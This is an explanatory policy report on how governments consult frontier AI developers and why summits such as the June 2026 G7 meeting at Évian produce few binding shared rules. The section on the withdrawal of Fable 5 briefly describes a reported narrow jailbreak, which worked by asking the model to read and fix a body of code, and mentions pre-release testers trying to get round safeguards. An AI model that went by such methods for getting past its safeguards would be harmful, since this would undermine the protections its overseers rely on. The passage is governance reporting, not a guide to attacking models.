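# How governments consult frontier AI developers, and why intergovernmental AI talks yield few shared rules

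## Who takes part in AI diplomacy, and what counts as a shared rule?

AI diplomacy is the talks in which governments look for common positions on how companies should build and test artificial intelligence, and who may buy and use it. Ministers and officials spend months on drafts before heads of government meet at summits. In the past few years, the heads of a few technology companies have joined the talks. In June 2026, G7 leaders met with AI executives at their annual summit in Évian, France. On September 29, President Donald Trump had lunch at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and several others, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

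Governments normally end a summit with an agreed text, called a communiqué, declaration or leaders' statement. On AI, most of these texts contain general statements, requests for more study, or promises that no court can enforce. To understand why, readers need to know who takes part in the talks and what would count as a shared rule.

### The companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Which companies count depends on what "near" means, and people who need a list define it differently.

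One list of frontier AI developers comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had experts grade nine companies. Five are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The institute started from the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as of April 11, 2026. It then considered whether each company was still investing in new frontier systems, and it reserved at least one place each for North America, Europe and Asia, so the list reflects geography as well as performance. It kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time. The list leaves out Moonshot, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3 model, the German broadcaster DW reports, unsettled financial markets in 2026.

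California legislators defined frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models. According to the definitions reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

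A computing threshold lets a company work out before training begins whether the law will apply. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, so a developer that gets the same results with less computing falls outside the definition. DW describes Chinese companies, which US curbs have cut off from the best chips, as building on "good enough" technology. The legislators seem to have expected the threshold to become outdated, since the department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change it.

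Leading Chinese developers appear to be months behind the frontier. Several of the leading open-weight models, whose makers publish the core parameters so that anyone can download and run them, are Chinese. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found a wider gap of about eight months for that system. It reports tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. These figures come from different tests and shouldn't be averaged. If the gap stays that size, a rule that covered only American companies would miss developers who reach the same capabilities within a year.

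A company's home country matters because a government has the most power over companies on its own soil. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used export controls, the laws that let a government forbid the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. A foreign government can bar a model from its own market, but it has no comparable power over the developer. Of the nine companies in the index, five are under US authority and three are under Chinese authority. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company.

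### What the companies know

Governments could write AI rules without the industry, but they invite executives largely because developers know things that officials do not. Developers know which data they used, which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policymakers sometimes lack this information when they have to make decisions.

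The gap is widest before a model goes on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that once a product is public, users complain about it and researchers, journalists and competitors examine it. A model that only a company's own staff can use gets none of this outside scrutiny, though it may well be more powerful than the public version. Companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal system read private code or start training runs. Regulators can't reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

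Kwon and Casper contrast this with other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site, and drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. In AI, officials need information to know what to oversee, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. California and New York have passed laws requiring companies to summarise their internal use of frontier models every quarter, but neither state can independently check the summaries. There is also no agreement on what a useful disclosure would contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

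In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods. The US government learned of the weaknesses from the companies, which consulted it on what to make public and when. A government without that kind of relationship has to wait until Washington or the developer tells it, or until the public announcement.

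Several countries have set up AI security institutes to reduce this dependence. These government bodies, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced models. They can carry out pre-release testing, examining a model before the company offers it to customers. But they have to get the model from the company, which can decide whether to provide it unless a law requires it to.

### The forums

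Governments discuss AI in at least eight settings. In most, they work by consensus, adopting a text only if no participating state objects.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Do companies have a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | France, the US, Canada, Japan, the UK, Italy and Germany, with the EU | Consensus | By invitation; a business group also sends recommendations |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Not among the leaders; a business forum and side meetings |
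| AI summits (Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Whoever the host invites | Each state chooses whether to endorse the declaration | Yes; companies attend and make pledges of their own |
| United Nations | 193 states | General Assembly resolutions, by vote or consensus; treaties for states that ratify them | No vote; companies may attend the AI dialogue and send written input |
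| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join some treaties | Treaties, for states that ratify them | As observers during drafting |
| OECD | About 40 mostly wealthy states | Consensus | Advisory, through a business committee |
| APEC | 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the US and China | Consensus, with voluntary follow-up | Advisory, through a business council |
| US-China leader meetings | The two presidents | Both must agree | No formal seat |

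The G7 is the loosest of the old forums. It has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). One member holds the presidency each year, hosts the summit and decides which outsiders to invite. The leaders' political advisers, or "sherpas", prepare the final declaration. This process can produce many documents. IDDRI, a French policy institute, counts nine consensus documents from the Évian summit alone.

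G7 leaders rarely hold formal sessions with company executives. Writing on the eve of the Évian session, Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, found only one precedent, a 2011 meeting with internet leaders at Deauville. Businesses usually go through the Business 7, an official group that negotiates its own recommendations on many subjects and presses the leaders to adopt them. The Évian session, by contrast, involved executives from a few leading AI firms and covered only AI.

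The G20 has a similar business forum, the B20. It met in Washington in November 2026 for three days of talks on trade, investment and growth, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *B20 Summit Opens in Washington* (2026). Executives also attend more specialised meetings. *Musk, Altman, Huang to speak at G20 tech meeting* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia would address a G20 gathering on AI regulation and emerging technologies.

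Membership is less fixed than the table suggests, because a host can choose whom to invite. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, and Trump announced well in advance that South Africa, a full member, would not be welcome at the Miami summit on December 14 and 15, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. The heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have not been invited either, the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul reports in *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale la summitul*, though 34 countries are due to send delegations. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, set up its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all governments. The organisers present it in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* as the first occasion on which every country has a seat.

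The forums also overlap, since Trump and Xi Jinping tend to meet on the sidelines of larger gatherings. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reports in *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20* that both were in Shenzhen for APEC in November 2026 and plan to meet again at the G20 in Florida.

The G7, the G20, APEC and the AI summits cannot make law. Their members can promise to legislate at home or to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but a communiqué creates no legal duty. States can negotiate treaties through the Council of Europe and the UN, and two presidents can always sign one. The choice of venue therefore partly explains why summit texts commit states to so little. It can't be the whole explanation, since governments choose their venues, and the same states are free to take a matter agreed at a summit to a body that can make it binding.

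### A scale of outcomes

The results of AI talks fall on a five-step scale. The quoted sentences are invented examples, all about testing a model before release.

1. In a general statement, governments express a view and nobody has to do anything. "We recognise that testing advanced AI models before release can help to protect the public."
2. A tasking gives work to officials, though still none to companies. "We ask our digital ministers to study the testing of advanced models before release and to report to us next year."
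3. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a government that no court or regulator can enforce as such. "We will give a government institute access to our most capable models at least 30 days before release." The company now has something to do and a date to do it by, but it may change its mind.
4. With a common technical standard, two or more states adopt the same specification. "A pre-release test consists of the 200 tasks in Annex A, which the tester runs with the model's safety filters switched off." A company can no longer decide for itself what "tested" means. The standard may still lack the force of law.
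5. A binding law or treaty creates a legal duty, and a breach has legal consequences. "No company may supply a model in the territory of a party before that party's testing body has completed the tests in Annex A. A company that does so shall pay a fine of up to 5 per cent of its annual revenue."

The scale measures how firmly a text binds its parties, not how much it requires of them, and a text can be high on one and low on the other. One example is the accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. (Its title refers to "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI since that day.) Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this.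 The companies have since accepted target dates of December 31, 2026 for the auditor and January 31, 2027 for the board committee's first review, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

These promises are fairly detailed but entirely voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and Trump called it morally binding, which concedes that it isn't legally binding. California's frontier AI law is less demanding in one respect, since Kwon and Casper find no requirement for independent verification in it. But the state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report a serious incident within 15 days, as the law requires, whereas a company that misses the accord's December deadline will face questions but no legal penalty under the accord.

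Some texts are hard to classify as either voluntary or binding. A company may decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the EU AI Act, whose duties the code spells out, applies to the company either way. The code is best treated as voluntary and the Act as binding, with any given promise classified by which of the two it rests on.

A shared rule is a requirement that two or more states have accepted in the same terms and that says what someone must or must not do. "States" here means countries, so California's law is binding but not shared. Laws with the same aim can still fail the "same terms" condition. Within the United States, for example, New York and California both require incident reports, but Kwon and Casper note that New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days, so a company that operates in both places has two rules to follow. A pledge signed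 by companies from several countries is not a shared rule either, because no state has required anything.

Only the fourth and fifth steps can yield shared rules in this sense, so governments can agree on a great deal in the first three and still produce few shared rules. There are exceptions, most obviously the EU AI Act, which is binding in 27 countries, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI. The question is why governments so seldom go beyond promises, even though they meet often and now include the companies in their talks.

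## Through what channels do governments consult frontier AI developers?

Officials consult frontier AI developers through informal meetings with chief executives, written understandings, drafting groups, private warnings and requests to test models. Most of these channels depend on the company's consent, which it can usually withdraw. In the United States, though, the difference between a request and an order became unclear in June 2026, when President Trump invited developers to share their models voluntarily and, ten days later, his Commerce Department forced one of them to take two models off the market.

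### Meetings with leaders

Meetings between heads of government and chief executives attract the most attention but probably convey the least technical information. In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. In a joint statement afterwards, they listed the topics they had discussed, from disinformation to existential threats, and said the companies would work with the government. The statement doesn't show what the companies had seen in their own models or whether Sunak had asked them to change anything.

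The lunches at Évian in June 2026 and at the White House that September included more executives, and the White House lunch ended, unusually, with a signed accord. An executive who reassures a prime minister has made no commitment unless somebody writes it down, and one-to-one conversations often leave no public record. They can still matter a good deal. In May 2026, phone calls from a few technology figures reportedly helped stop Trump from signing an executive order on AI, hours before the ceremony.

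### Memoranda of understanding

The British government's technology department signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced each one. A memorandum of understanding sets out what two parties intend to do together, but it isn't a contract, so neither side can sue if the other doesn't follow through.

The three memoranda cover much more than safety. Anthropic agreed with the government to explore uses of its Claude models in public services. OpenAI's memorandum includes investment in British data centres and a programme for sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools, planned an automated materials laboratory in Britain, and agreed to do safety research with the institute.

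The technology department is therefore a prospective customer of these companies, seeks their investment, and is the parent department of the body that tests their models. These roles give the companies a reason to keep talking to the department and give ministers a reason not to press the companies too hard, though the memoranda alone are not evidence that ministers have held back.

### Testing agreements

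Government testers learn far more about a model than ministers do. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements were to give the government access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Testers with this access can look for dangerous abilities, try to get round the safeguards and report their findings to the company, which then decides what to do about them. The agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the briefing, and didn't include every frontier developer.

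The UK AI Security Institute has sometimes tested models alongside its US counterpart. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. The joint reports set no standard that either government required companies to meet, though work like this could lead to a common technical standard, because testers from two governments have to agree on which tests to run.

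The American side has since become less open. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political appointees will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring it money and prominence. Outsiders now have little way of telling who is right, because the published evaluations were the main evidence of what the centre does.

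### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The European Commission consulted developers about its code of practice for general-purpose AI, drawn up under the EU AI Act. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organisations, including companies, academics and campaign groups, commented on successive drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. This is the only channel described here in which anyone could follow how the text changed, because the drafts were public.

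The finished code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs that chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market, though the public sees less than the office does.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, as did Amazon and Microsoft. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included none of the leading Chinese developers. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life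 Institute's index, four had signed in full, one in part and four not at all.

### Confidential security disclosures

Sometimes a company finds something that it thinks a government should hear about before the public does. The best-documented case is the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in internet cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the conversations about them back to the summer, well before the announcements of December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

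In response, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do this kind of research only through tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company complied. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reads the companies' later joint statement as a sign that they are still running encryption tests. In that statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

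The public heard about all this in a confusing order, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reconstruct:

- On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the age of quantum computers.
- On Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to upgrade their encryption faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call, and the NSA and two other government offices put out a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
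- On Saturday, after cryptocurrency prices had plunged, OpenAI, Anthropic and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm things down.

The companies explained only then that the weaknesses they had reported privately were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had announced on Monday. The newer, quantum-resistant standards that the NSA wants everyone to adopt don't have those weaknesses.

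Others knew some of the details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had received a briefing but couldn't yet share everything, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Heise reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. At least one foreign government therefore knew enough to confirm the finding, though the public record doesn't show who told it or when.

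The companies cite no law that required them to come forward. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, pointed instead to the White House accord, in which the companies had promised to act responsibly. A government that relies on this channel trusts a company to recognise a danger and report it promptly.

### Early access under the June 2026 executive order

With Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, Trump tried to turn informal cooperation into a procedure. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and the administration wanted to see such models before criminals or foreign governments could use them. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It is meant to work like this:

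1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer with a model in progress asks the government whether the model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and intellectual-property terms protect what the developer hands over.
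4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies or banks, strengthen their defences early.
5. The developer releases the model to the partners and, when it is ready, to everyone else.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to release a covered model to its partners on March 1 and to the public three weeks later, it could give the government access as early as January 30, 51 days before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days, or none, would still be within the wording of the order.

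The order doesn't require a model to pass the tests before release, and it gives no official the power to hold a model back when the period ends. The tests measure only hacking ability, so the order wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Developers that take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Once federal systems hold this material, they become a target for theft.

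In the months before the order, some officials wanted to go further than voluntary access. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The industry and other parts of the White House pushed back. By May the draft was voluntary and already ruled out mandatory licensing. But it allowed the government access for up to 90 days, three times as long as the final order does, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

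Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office. The ceremony was called off hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, and other technology leaders. The legal publication Lawfare described two objections to the draft. The louder was that reviews would slow American developers in their race with China, and the other was that a voluntary system could become licensing in practice. Twelve days after the planned ceremony, Trump signed the version with 30 days.

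The shorter period may not answer the second objection, because a review that companies dare not refuse is a form of licensing whether it lasts 30 days or 90. It does reduce the harm from delay, which helps with the worry about China. In its brief *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the Washington lobbying firm BGR expected some disagreement about the length but judged the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

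Only a small group knows how the finished framework compares with the order. The agencies met their August 1 deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

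### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government about Fable 5, which it had released to the public three days earlier, and the related Mythos 5. The Commerce Department was using export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers.

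The government cited national security. Its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but the company understood from conversations with officials that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

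Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. On the evidence, it distinguished a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, from a narrow one, which works only in particular circumstances. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The method that worried the government, as Anthropic understood it, was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

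Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process with clear, fair rules based on technical facts. It said this directive met none of those standards.

It's hard to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was, because Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and the government hasn't published its case in comparable detail. The procedural complaint is easier to assess. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute in the weeks before the launch, but the testing didn't protect it from a sudden order. The voluntary framework couldn't have helped either, because the agencies hadn't yet written it. Taken literally, the directive also shut out the British officials who had just helped test the model.

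The Trump administration and Anthropic were already in a separate dispute over the company's limits on using its technology for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while another upheld a designation that lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its systems. This history makes it harder to see the June directive as a purely technical decision, though it doesn't show that the security concern was a pretext.

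The controls lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 30 that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Fable 5 began returning gradually on July 1, and Anthropic said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for release to US organisations.

### Is this licensing in practice?

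While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and agreed to the government's request to start with a small group of trusted partners. On June 26 it announced the limited release and said publicly that it didn't think this kind of government access process should become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records. Altman called the change "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

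Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a "de facto" licensing system. He makes this claim in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare (Conner 2026), and explained his reasoning at length in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his account, no single step creates a licensing regime, but the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it, as a licensing authority would. OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product.

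Critics on the right had reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of OpenAI's announcement that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary system of prior approval. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, later said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

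The administration replies by citing the order's statement that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the point, and Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime (quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

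That reading of the order is correct, but it doesn't refute Conner's point. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under one section of the order. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control powers, which that section neither grants nor restricts. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence, in the ordinary legal sense, before it could let a foreigner use Fable 5.

It's harder to show that the government now licenses new models as a general practice. OpenAI complied with a request, and we don't know what would have happened if it had refused. The most striking evidence is VandeHei's December 6 report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased ones. If the report is accurate, Conner is largely right. But VandeHei names no models and doesn't say what legal power the officials used, so we can't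 tell whether these were orders or requests that companies chose to follow.

The companies may in some ways be worse off than under a formal licence, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal. Conner thinks a president may sometimes need the power to restrict a model, so he doesn't want Congress to abolish it. He wants it to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

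The secrecy also limits what other countries can do. Conner's open questions include whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test. Governments also can't adopt the American terms as a shared rule without knowing what they are.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Who deals with whom | What information passes | What the public sees | What obligation follows |
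|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings | Heads of government and chief executives | General views on risks and policy | A short statement or nothing | None, unless the parties sign something |
| UK memoranda of understanding | The technology department with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Plans for public services, investment and research; some technical information | The broad terms | None in law |
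| Testing agreements | CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute with developers | Access to models, often before release; test results | Some evaluations; CAISI has stopped publishing its research | The company decides how to act on the findings |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts and the Commission with about a thousand participants | Comments on drafts; later, reports on the most capable models | The drafts, the final code and the list of signatories | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act binds companies either way |
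| Security disclosures | Developers with the NSA and CAISI | Specific weaknesses that models have found | A general warning, months later and without the methods | None known; the NSA asked for a pause |
| Early access under the June 2026 order | Developers with the NSA and other US agencies | Access to covered models for up to 30 days | The order, but not the framework | None on paper; companies may fear the consequences of refusing |
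| Export-control directive | The Commerce Department to Anthropic | An order, with the reasons given only in conversation | Mainly the company's account | Binding at once |

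## What did G7 leaders and AI chief executives settle at Évian in June 2026?

On June 17, 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains in the French Alps, President Trump and the other G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies. One of them was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which the US government had forced to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days earlier. We know more about this lunch than about most such meetings because several attendees talked about it afterwards.

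The participants who spoke publicly broadly agreed that democracies should cooperate on frontier AI. But the group didn't settle what tests a model should pass or who should run them, and the non-US governments left without a firm promise that they could keep using American models.

### Who was at the table

The lunch was closed to journalists. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), Trump sat between Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the host, Emmanuel Macron, sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Trump brought his secretaries of state and the treasury, along with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the directive against Anthropic. France also hosted the only earlier session of this kind, at Deauville in 2011.

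The National reported that Macron had invited 12 technology executives. Besides OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Salesforce, news reports name Meta, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI, Britain's Synthesia and India's Sarvam. Only five of these 12 companies appear in the Future of Life Institute's index of leading developers. Neither xAI nor any Chinese company attended.

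Macron invited at least one company from every G7 member, though he could have sent far fewer invitations if he had wanted only the companies whose models alarm governments. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) interprets the guest list as a sign that the other members see dependence on the United States as a liability. The list alone is weak evidence, since Macron may simply have been polite, but his remarks that week and those of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, also suggest this.

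### What the executives asked for

Altman's request is the best documented, because OpenAI released excerpts from his speech. Newsday (2026) reported that he wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse the capabilities and risks of models impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. He also told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He added that OpenAI was an American company and would be subject to American law, though it recognised the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room. That recognition gave them no protection against another order like the one Anthropic had just received.

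Hassabis asked for a standards body led by the United States, working closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stick together against authoritarian governments. Axios reported both remarks, which were made behind closed doors, and says it confirmed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Canada agreed to the idea of an American-led coalition, though Carney doesn't seem to have said so publicly at the summit.

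In his published remarks, Altman calls for global standards but doesn't say who should lead. After the lunch, his head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described something closer to Hassabis's plan. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Lehane says countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum where democracies could try to agree on safety standards, and that the United States would lead the process. But these standards would be global only if China adopted them too, and Chinese developers are just months behind the frontier.

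Lehane spoke on the record, but he was describing what other people had said about his own boss's proposal. Another OpenAI official, whom Semafor doesn't name, said Carney had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Carney, who once chaired the board, made the comparison publicly in September, which supports this part of OpenAI's account. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, gave the Associated Press a more modest summary of the lunch: "I think the consensus was we need something."

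### What the governments said

Macron gave the fullest account of any leader. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026), he said the participants had agreed to spend the coming months building a platform where several democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security risks. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. He didn't say that the United States would lead it.

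Trump told reporters that the meeting had been "excellent", that AI was going to be "the biggest thing ever", and that America was ahead of China and had to be careful. He did not mention a forum or common standards in the remarks Axios quotes. The claim that Washington had agreed to a joint effort therefore rests mainly on statements by Macron and Lehane, who both wanted such an agreement.

Carney kept expectations low before the summit, saying there would be no "mission accomplished" banner at the end because the issues were too complex (Fortune, 2026).

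### What the leaders put in writing

The leaders issued nine joint texts, all unanimous according to Macron, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking. Some accounts of the summit wrongly say they issued none, perhaps because no text is devoted to frontier AI. But the statement on economic growth has a paragraph about frontier models, and the call for a safer digital space for minors has several passages on AI. The main passages are as follows.

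| What the leaders wrote | Who has to act | Deadline | Place on the scale of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks | Officials | None | Step 2, tasking |
| The G7 cyber expert group should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate" | Officials | None | Step 2, tasking |
| Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with existing G7 groups | Nobody in particular | None | Step 1, general statement |
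| Common standards for assessing AI models help in judging the effect on minors' safety | Nobody | None | Step 1, general statement |
| Companies should make chatbots safer for minors by default | Companies, if they choose | None | Step 1, general statement |
| Ministers should meet regularly and assess progress on principles for protecting minors | Officials | End of 2026 | Step 2, tasking |

The finance ministers are to consider productivity and jobs as well as the financial system, and to coordinate with supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. The leaders thus gave the industry a place in the follow-up talks but didn't say what the talks should produce.

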